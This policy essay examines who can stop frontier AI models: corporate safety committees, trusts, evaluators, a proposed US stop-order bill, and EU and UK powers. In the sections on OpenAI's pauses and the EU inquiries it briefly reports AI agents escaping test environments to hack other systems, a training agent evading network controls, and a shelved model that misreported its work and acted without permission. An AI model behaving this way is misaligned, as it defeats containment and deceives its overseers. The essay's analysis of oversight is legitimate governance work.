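An appeal lets someone else correct a bad decision without punishing the people who made it. The choice of appeals judges matters because a government could pack the appeals body instead of attacking the original one. The veto also has to stay in force during the appeal, or the developer could release the model before the judges ruled. Short deadlines for the ruling would keep the veto from becoming an indefinite ban.

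Elected politicians could also have the power to override a single decision, though using it would take some political capital. This can make attacking the veto body less attractive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government would gain 100 from breaking the body, and 80 of that comes from one blocked model. An attack has a 0.6 chance of success and uses up 40 in political capital, so its expected net gain is 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20. An override has only a 0.5 chance of success but uses up 15, so its expected net gain is 0.5 × 80 − 15 = 25. The government would do better to try the override, which would leave the body with its members and powers.

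The public may also accept an override more easily, since Engst and Gschwend's respondents disliked a 75 percent parliamentary override less than letting the government choose half the judges. But the override must be difficult enough that the government can't use it every time a developer complains. It should also need votes from outside the governing party, because a threshold that one party can reach alone gives little protection, as Hungary showed. If the vote were recorded and the reasons published, voters would at least know who had taken responsibility for the release.

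Of these replies, the override seems the best answer to a veto body that refuses too much, because it corrects one mistake without weakening later decisions. It doesn't help with a captured body that approves everything. In that case, outsiders such as insurers or other regulators would need a right to appeal against approvals, and members would have to be removable for proven neglect. A hostile government could abuse the removal rule, so someone it doesn't control should decide whether members were neglectful.

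## Stop powers inside AI companies today

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work on their most advanced models for safety reasons. As far as is publicly known, management chose all of these delays. Both companies also have bodies that might be able to force unwilling managers to pause, but none is known to have done so.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's strongest formal veto belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors. The committee dates from 2024, but its current powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the nonprofit's restructuring plan in court because they oversee charities in their states. They agreed not to object after OpenAI made several promises.

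Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the main rules for safety oversight at OpenAI. The company's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee is part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, whose board appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also tell Jennings before it makes major changes to its governance.

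These promises give state officials a clear basis to act if OpenAI weakens the committee. They would not help against a walkout like the one in 2023. They specifically cover halting releases, but it is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run.

The committee depends on the rest of the Foundation's board, which can change the committee's members. At the restructuring, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI promised to add a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board within a year. The Foundation also owned about 26 percent of the company, so a long halt would reduce its own wealth.

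Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays until OpenAI had added safeguards. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release.

Most safety decisions start below board level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 rules for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's safety committee oversees the decision. The advisory group has no veto, and its members work for the leaders they advise.

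### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

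Jain explained the decision but did not necessarily make it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, and CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, both attribute it to OpenAI without naming a person or committee. The company's rules leave such decisions to its leadership, so OpenAI's leaders most likely accepted the advice of their safety staff. There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee ordered the shelving or that Altman wanted to release the model.

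The leaders had other reasons to be cautious that week. Altman had publicly supported a slowdown, OpenAI had just paused some training, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Shelving one version also meant giving up much less than abandoning the whole line of models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

### Training pauses and a 35-second switch

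OpenAI had already paused some training that summer. In July, its AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training to strengthen the company's security. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI announced the pause, that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on.

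In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training found a gap in the company's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the task. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the safety document OpenAI published in November.

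OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI says it will pause training or cancel a release if the evidence of safety falls short. The advisory group may examine these decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

OpenAI also built a central system, the Control Room, that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if researchers have not put a stop function in their own programs. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output. As with a reactor licence, a breakdown in the safety system stops the work.

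The switch makes an order quick to carry out, but it gives no one new authority to issue one, so it cannot help if the person in charge refuses. The September incident suggests that deciding takes longer than carrying out the order. A 35-second switch saves little time if people need two hours to agree to use it.

A stricter rule may follow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Astra announcement, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). The people who want to continue would then bear the burden of proof, as applicants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and its own managers would still decide whether the documents were good enough.

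### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct power over models, but it can choose most of the directors who supervise the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes this structure. The trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors, and the company's seven founders elect the other three, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

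Anthropic's founders keep control through a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, so public investors cannot outvote them. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

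The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, serve one-year terms. They choose their own successors, which protects against investors or managers filling the seats with allies. They also may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they have less to gain from a profitable release.

The trust's majority on the board depends on four directors, but it can be sure of choosing only three. If it appoints the fourth, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. In a serious dispute, the staff could therefore decide who controls the board. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff had to threaten to leave to get that kind of influence. A formal vote is less destructive, but employees who own shares may have their own reasons to want a release.

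The trust can also lose its board majority if one of its seats is empty. In October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, so the board was split evenly between directors chosen by the trust and directors chosen by the shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the share sale. Dario Amodei, whom the board is supposed to supervise, therefore had the deciding vote. Unlike the judges of the Southern African tribunal, the trust could have proposed someone to fill the empty seat.

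The trust's powers have no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise as the trust gained power. The trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, according to loops. The company's charter gives shareholders no separate way to override the trust.

If the 2023 rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards it, the other stockholders hold only 49.9 percent and cannot change the trust alone. The founders could not reach a supermajority alone either, but they could if enough investors joined them. Such an alliance is plausible because both groups would lose money from a long halt.

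The trust is not known to have used its directors to stop a model. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

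Amodei's announcement shows that the chief executive can order a pause, but not that the trust could order one if he disagreed. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that a harder test is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

### Evaluators who can publish but not halt

Both companies have also given outsiders internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

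METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research tested those terms. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR still published its conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also said that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration. METR could therefore use its right to publish, but readers could not check much of its argument.

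OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

None of these evaluators can halt anything. They also need the companies' permission to do their work, so a company that disliked their reports could presumably end or narrow their access. Financial dependence is a smaller problem for METR, which by 2025 had accepted free model access and computing credits from AI companies but no payment for its evaluations.

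Even so, good evaluators can make an internal veto more likely to work. A board that hears from METR has a source its chief executive cannot promote or dismiss. Altman had that power over the two executives who supplied the evidence against him in 2023.

### A supervisor with a short list of stops

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that Anthropic's comparison with banks leaves out what makes bank supervision work. The bank does not control its supervisor's pay. The supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and everyone knows the next step in advance. The supervisor can also intervene directly, for instance by freezing a product.

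One proposal would put an independent team with the same features inside each frontier developer. All participating companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so no company would pay its own supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to its board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person holding the stop power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

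The supervisor could stop only actions on a short published list:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, the closed environment that keeps them away from other systems.

An emergency stop would be brief unless the independent body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly. The supervisor would publish every override, with the reason and the name of the person responsible. It would also record its decisions not to act, to help outsiders detect a strategic retreat, which usually leaves no trace. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Swiss regulator FINMA, which worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

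The narrow list and separate funding address weaknesses that hurt the FTC. But the independent body, the last step of the ladder, would be poorly equipped to decide whether a training run should remain suspended. The paper's outline describes it as a group of five to seven people who judge companies' published answers about who holds control. They would not evaluate models and could not stop anything.

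Its funding could be fragile too. No contributor may provide more than 20 percent, so the body needs at least five contributors. If five paid equal shares and one left, the other four would each provide 25 percent of the remaining funding, which breaks the rule. Investors such as pension funds may contribute, which would help, but many of them own shares in the companies.

The harder problem is that a company must agree to all this by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to a country the contract does not cover. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business, but still conclude that durable oversight will need a law.

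Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying a stop would cost a company $5 billion and leaving the contract would cost $1 billion, so the company would leave. If its cloud provider and insurer then dropped it, and replacing them cost another $6 billion, leaving would cost $7 billion in total and the company would do better to obey.

That works only if these businesses are willing to drop a valuable customer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic went public in November, Google bought about $10 billion of its shares and Broadcom about $1 billion. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing to help pay for the equipment. A stop that cut Anthropic's revenue would hurt Broadcom as supplier, lender and shareholder. Microsoft had a similar mix of interests in OpenAI in 2023, when it helped defeat OpenAI's board.

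Rosenbacke and colleagues also worry that a binding stop would put the first company to sign at a disadvantage. They suggest that it take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, like a treaty. For now, they ask only that each company publish who can stop what, who can override them, and whether anyone has used or tested the power. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea, but publishing this information would take little effort and would have shown who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

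### Chosen pauses and imposed ones

| Body | What it can stop | Who can remove its members | Who can overrule or limit it | Known use against management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Releases | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, by changing its members | None |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership | None |
| Anthropic's trust | Nothing directly | The trustees, who choose successors each year | Staff, over one director; a large stockholder majority | None |
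| METR at Anthropic | Nothing | Presumably Anthropic, by ending access | Anthropic can redact | Critical reports, no stop |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Nothing | Presumably OpenAI, by ending access | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | None |
| Proposed supervisor | Three listed actions | Not the company | The independent body | Does not exist yet |

Managers who choose a pause can also choose when it ends. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic planned a pause of at least six weeks. These delays had real costs and were more than publicity, but they do not show whether a veto would work, because nobody had to make an unwilling company obey. OpenAI's board tried to overrule management in 2023 and failed. The clearest case of a frontier developer stopping against its wishes is Anthropic's in June 2026, when the order came from the Commerce Department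 rather than from inside the company.

As with courts, a lack of open conflict proves little about a safety committee's power. OpenAI's leaders might have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because they expected the Safety and Security Committee to refuse it, or the committee might have stayed silent because it expected to lose. Only a dated record of what management planned, what the safety staff advised and what the committee was prepared to do could show what happened.

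The known events show that the objections had some effect, since OpenAI had planned an October launch and dropped the plan after its researchers complained. But under the company's rules, the leaders who accepted that advice in September can reject the same advice about the next model unless the committee steps in.

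## Stop powers in law and in current bills

A law could make a company's managers stop a model even when they had rejected their safety staff's advice. The European Commission has had such a power since August 2026, but only over models offered in the European Union. The United Kingdom tests models but cannot stop them. In the United States, the most detailed proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

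Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also saw flaws.

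### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

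The secretary would normally act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing one, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. A final order needs a written finding that states the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

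Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic was not tied to the danger in this way.

The bill also blocks some ways of evading an order. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by renaming the model. The order also binds affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly joins in the forbidden activity, which might include a cloud provider that kept running the model.

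A developer can request a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order. The government has to show its evidence and prove it adequate, but the secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, runs the hearing. No court can review a provisional order before a final one replaces it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. An 18-day stop like the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge examining the evidence.

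The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the district court suspends it. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder for the government to improvise another order like the one in June, although officials could claim a different reason, such as foreign espionage. It would also mean that if the secretary refused to act on an imminent catastrophic risk, nobody else in the federal government could use that risk as a reason to step in.

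### Who holds the power and who pays the verifiers

The president appoints the commerce secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the secretary at will. The secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security, and the bill does not protect that official from dismissal. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before issuing an order but would not need the under secretary's agreement.

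Much of the evidence would come from independent verification organizations, private bodies that the under secretary licenses. Each of the largest developers must hire one to assess its safety measures at least every six months. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The developer chooses its own verifier and would presumably pay it, though the bill does not specify who pays. A separate section on annual audits allows developers to pay their auditors, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to later regulations. It protects verifiers from most lawsuits, but a verifier can lose its licence if it misses a serious problem.

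A verifier that wants to keep its client still has an incentive to call a risk serious but not imminent. The under secretary could reduce this incentive by assigning verifiers and paying them from a common fund.

The system would also take time to build. The under secretary has 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers must then hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes an OpenAI policy proposal for making obligations depend on earlier steps that the proposal leaves out. The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for most of its steps, but not for publishing the methods for technical assessments. Until the department publishes those methods, the secretary does not need a technical assessment to issue a final order.

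### One stop order, day by day

Suppose a verifier finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The developer disagrees and wants to keep selling the model. The secretary issues a provisional order three days later. The developer requests a hearing on the last possible day, and a final order follows on day 42.

| Day | What happens under the bill | How pressure could prevent or end the stop |
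|---|---|---|
| −3 | The verifier has 72 hours to alert the secretary | It decides that the risk is not "imminent" and keeps its client |
| −3 to 0 | The secretary consults the under secretary and may give the developer notice | An investor calls the president, who tells the secretary to do nothing |
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect | The developer ignores it, and the attorney general does not sue |
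| 3 | Four committees of Congress have received the order | The developer's allies threaten the department's budget |
| 10 | The developer requests a hearing | It also asks a court to declare the law unconstitutional |
| 40 | The secretary must decide by now | The secretary finds the evidence inadequate or makes no decision |
| 42 | The secretary issues and publishes a final order | The secretary does not sign, and the provisional order expires on day 45 |
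| 43 to 53 | The developer sues, and the court sets a schedule within ten days | A judge suspends the order |
| 60 to 74 | The developer applies to have the order lifted and gets an answer within 14 days | The secretary lifts it in return for an unrelated promise |
| 132 | The final order expires unless the secretary has renewed it | The secretary lets it expire |

The process is weakest between days 40 and 45. Once a developer has asked for a hearing, the secretary must decide the case before issuing a final order. If the secretary never decides, the provisional order expires, and the secretary cannot issue another unless the facts are materially different. An early request leaves less time, because a provisional order expires seven days after the hearing decision. A president who wanted the model back on sale would only need the secretary to miss a deadline, much as governments ended the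 SADC Tribunal's work by appointing no judges.

Pressure before day 0 would be the hardest for outsiders to notice. The bill does not require the secretary to answer a verifier's warning or to explain a decision not to act. The secretary's twice-yearly reports to Congress must list the orders issued but need not list warnings that led to no order.

### What $10 million a day would buy

Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation for each day it continues. The maximum penalty for a single violation lasting 45 days would therefore be $450 million.

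How severe that penalty is depends on the company. The bill's top tier, whose members must hire verifiers, starts at $5 billion of revenue over three years, along with $10 billion of spending on AI, though emergency orders can also reach smaller developers. A company with exactly $5 billion of revenue, spread evenly over the three years, would take in about $205 million in 45 days, which is less than half the penalty.

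Anthropic, by contrast, announced in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. At that rate it takes in about $3.7 billion in 45 days, and the maximum penalty would be roughly 12 percent of that. If the suspended model earned a quarter of the revenue, the company would collect about $925 million by disobeying, more than twice the penalty, before the cost of running the model.

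Executives would probably worry more about prison, since anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years. Once the government proves a violation, courts must also order compliance, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. State attorneys general can help enforce the bill's reporting rules, but only the U.S. attorney general can sue to enforce a stop order. The president can dismiss the U.S. attorney general and pardon an executive convicted of a federal crime.

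### Two amendments to the FRONTIER Act

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* almost certainly prevents Congress from protecting the secretary from dismissal, but Congress could still make it harder for the secretary to give in to pressure quietly.

One amendment would keep a provisional order in force until the secretary issues a decision after the hearing. To stop the government from delaying on purpose, the developer could ask a judge to end the order after day 45. Some harmless models might stay off the market for a few extra weeks.

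A second amendment would require the secretary to give Congress written reasons for rejecting a verifier's warning or lifting an order early. Before lifting an order, the secretary would also have to get an outside laboratory, not chosen by the developer, to repeat the test and publish the result. The president could still insist on releasing a model that failed, but the failure would be public. OFHEO's findings against Fannie Mae became much harder to attack after the SEC confirmed them. A repeat test might take a week or two, and parts of the result would have to stay secret.

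The amendment about reasons would probably be easier to pass, because it gives the government no new power over companies. Neither amendment would help if the secretary and Congress both wanted the model released.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft covers dangers similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department could not issue a stop order itself and would have to persuade a federal court to do so (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

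The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

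The evaluators would certify themselves, without a licence or government standards. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Both bills would override some state laws on AI safety, but Hashim reports that only Anthropic's was written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He credits the draft with better provisions on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

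The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework called for government authority to block dangerous deployments, standards for evaluators, and penalties linked to a company's global revenue. It also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

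The draft would make stopping a model slow and difficult, as its critics say, but their comparison with the FRONTIER Act leaves out an advantage of using a court. A federal judge has life tenure, so a president cannot get an order lifted by threatening to dismiss the judge, and a developer cannot offer the judge a deal about its next model. Anthropic had good reason to care about this after its treatment in 2026, but it also had an obvious interest in making orders against itself harder to get.

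The best change would be to combine the two bills. The Commerce Department could issue a provisional order at once and then have, say, 14 days to ask a judge to extend it. The developer would lose some sales if the department was wrong, but the model would not remain available to the public until a hearing. The law should also require the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model in use. Judges are not AI specialists, so they would need their own technical advisers, which would add some time. Under the combined bill, a president could still tell the department never to go to court.

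### Amodei's proposals and the next Congress

In June, Amodei argued that the government should regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical testing. In the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, he proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

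One advantage of the waiting period over a stop order is that it applies automatically, so no official has to provoke a powerful company by starting it. But somebody still has to decide which models count as "much stronger", and a developer would have a strong incentive to describe a large advance as a small one.

Amodei also differed from the October draft on state laws. He wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agreed with this and with Amodei's view that obeying the law should not shield companies from lawsuits.

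Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and an agreement with China. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would shape the rules to suit itself.

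The case record best supports a waiting period that ends only after a published test by someone the developer does not pay. An outside body should also set the criteria for a "much stronger" model in advance. Requiring an independent test could make each delay longer than 90 days and would require more testers than the government has now. It would also lose support from companies that accept a short, predictable wait but not an open-ended one.

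The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in its last few weeks, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The new Congress will probably begin with the same competing ideas. One is the FRONTIER Act. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Another is a set of principles from Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role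 in AI safety framework*). Legislators will also have to settle how much state law to override. Any bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so Congress may find it easiest to agree on testing and leave out stop powers.

### The European Commission's new powers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion of revenue, the maximum fine is $900 million, twice the cost of the 45-day violation under the FRONTIER Act.

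The first inquiries concern Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked how the companies contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests in which the agents escaped. The Commission could keep a finished model out of Europe, but it probably could not stop a company from training it or using it for research elsewhere.

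EU governments and the European Parliament choose the commissioners, and neither AI companies nor the US government can dismiss them. But the US government can apply pressure in other ways. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules harmed American technology companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. The US had already revoked Moraes's visa, and Brazil's court convicted Bolsonaro anyway.

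The Commission may be easier to pressure than that court, because it also negotiates trade for the EU. A commissioner could fear that a strict decision about an American model would lead to tariffs on European cars. The AI Act also lets the Commission accept a company's commitments in place of further action. This is sensible when the commitments reduce the danger, but the Commission could also use it to end a case quietly under pressure.

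An independent EU agency could make these decisions instead, with a director whom the Commission could not dismiss over a ruling. This would separate AI safety from trade talks, but the agency would take years to set up, and its decisions would be less accountable to elected politicians. A quicker change would build on the Act's panel of independent scientists, who can already warn the Commission about dangerous models. The Act could require the Commission to publish its answer to each warning within 30 days, with secret details removed. A public deadline would leave less room for private negotiation, including talks that might have solved the problem.

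### The United Kingdom's testers

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It has no statute of its own and relies on developers for access. If it finds a serious danger, it can warn the developer and ministers, but it cannot delay a release.

Ministers can change what the UK's AI Security Institute does without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it, from the AI Safety Institute, to emphasize national security, and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That change may have been reasonable, but a later minister could narrow the institute's work in the same way after an embarrassing test result.

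Under the voluntary arrangement, developers may share more because testers cannot punish them, and the institute could begin work in 2023 without waiting for a law. However, a developer that expects a bad result can withhold its model.

The most useful change would be a law giving the institute the right to test models before release and tell Parliament when a developer refuses. Any stop power should go to a separate regulator with a fixed budget and members whom ministers could not dismiss over a decision. Separating testing from the stop power would preserve some of the developers' trust in the testers. But the regulator would need time to read the evidence, and companies might respond by releasing their models later in Britain than elsewhere. Parliament could also repeal the law by an ordinary majority, so the regulator would still need supporters there.

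### A licensing board for a single AGI project

Some proposals would move the most advanced AI work into one government-led project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). One proposed safeguard for such a project is an oversight board modelled on nuclear licensing. The project would have to show that each major step, such as training or using a much more powerful system, was safe and get the board's permission before taking it.

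A single project would be easier to supervise in some ways. The board would have one applicant and a known set of data centres to watch, and no domestic competitor could overtake the project if it obeyed. Vacancies on the board would delay new work instead of letting it proceed, as they do at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

But the commission licenses mainly private companies, whereas this board would have to refuse the government that created it. A closer nuclear precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites where the US government makes and stores nuclear weapons. Congress gave the board an advisory role in this national security work rather than a veto, so the energy secretary can reject its recommendations.

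An American president would lead the project and could probably also dismiss the board's members. Secrecy would keep the public from learning why the board had objected, and other companies could not offer a safer alternative. This design gives the veto body more formal authority than any of the others, but it also gives it the most dangerous opponent.

The strongest protection would be to make the project international and let each partner government appoint and dismiss only its own board members. Members should stay in office until their successors take over, so that no single government could empty the board as Zimbabwe emptied the SADC Tribunal. The partners could also host some of the data centres, which would let them enforce a refusal to license training by not running it there.

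This would slow decisions and require governments to share closely guarded secrets. It might also be politically impossible, since a government that starts such a project to get ahead of its rivals is unlikely to let other countries stop it. A purely national project could more easily let judges with security clearances review its licences, but those judges would have to rule against their own government on a matter it called vital to national security.
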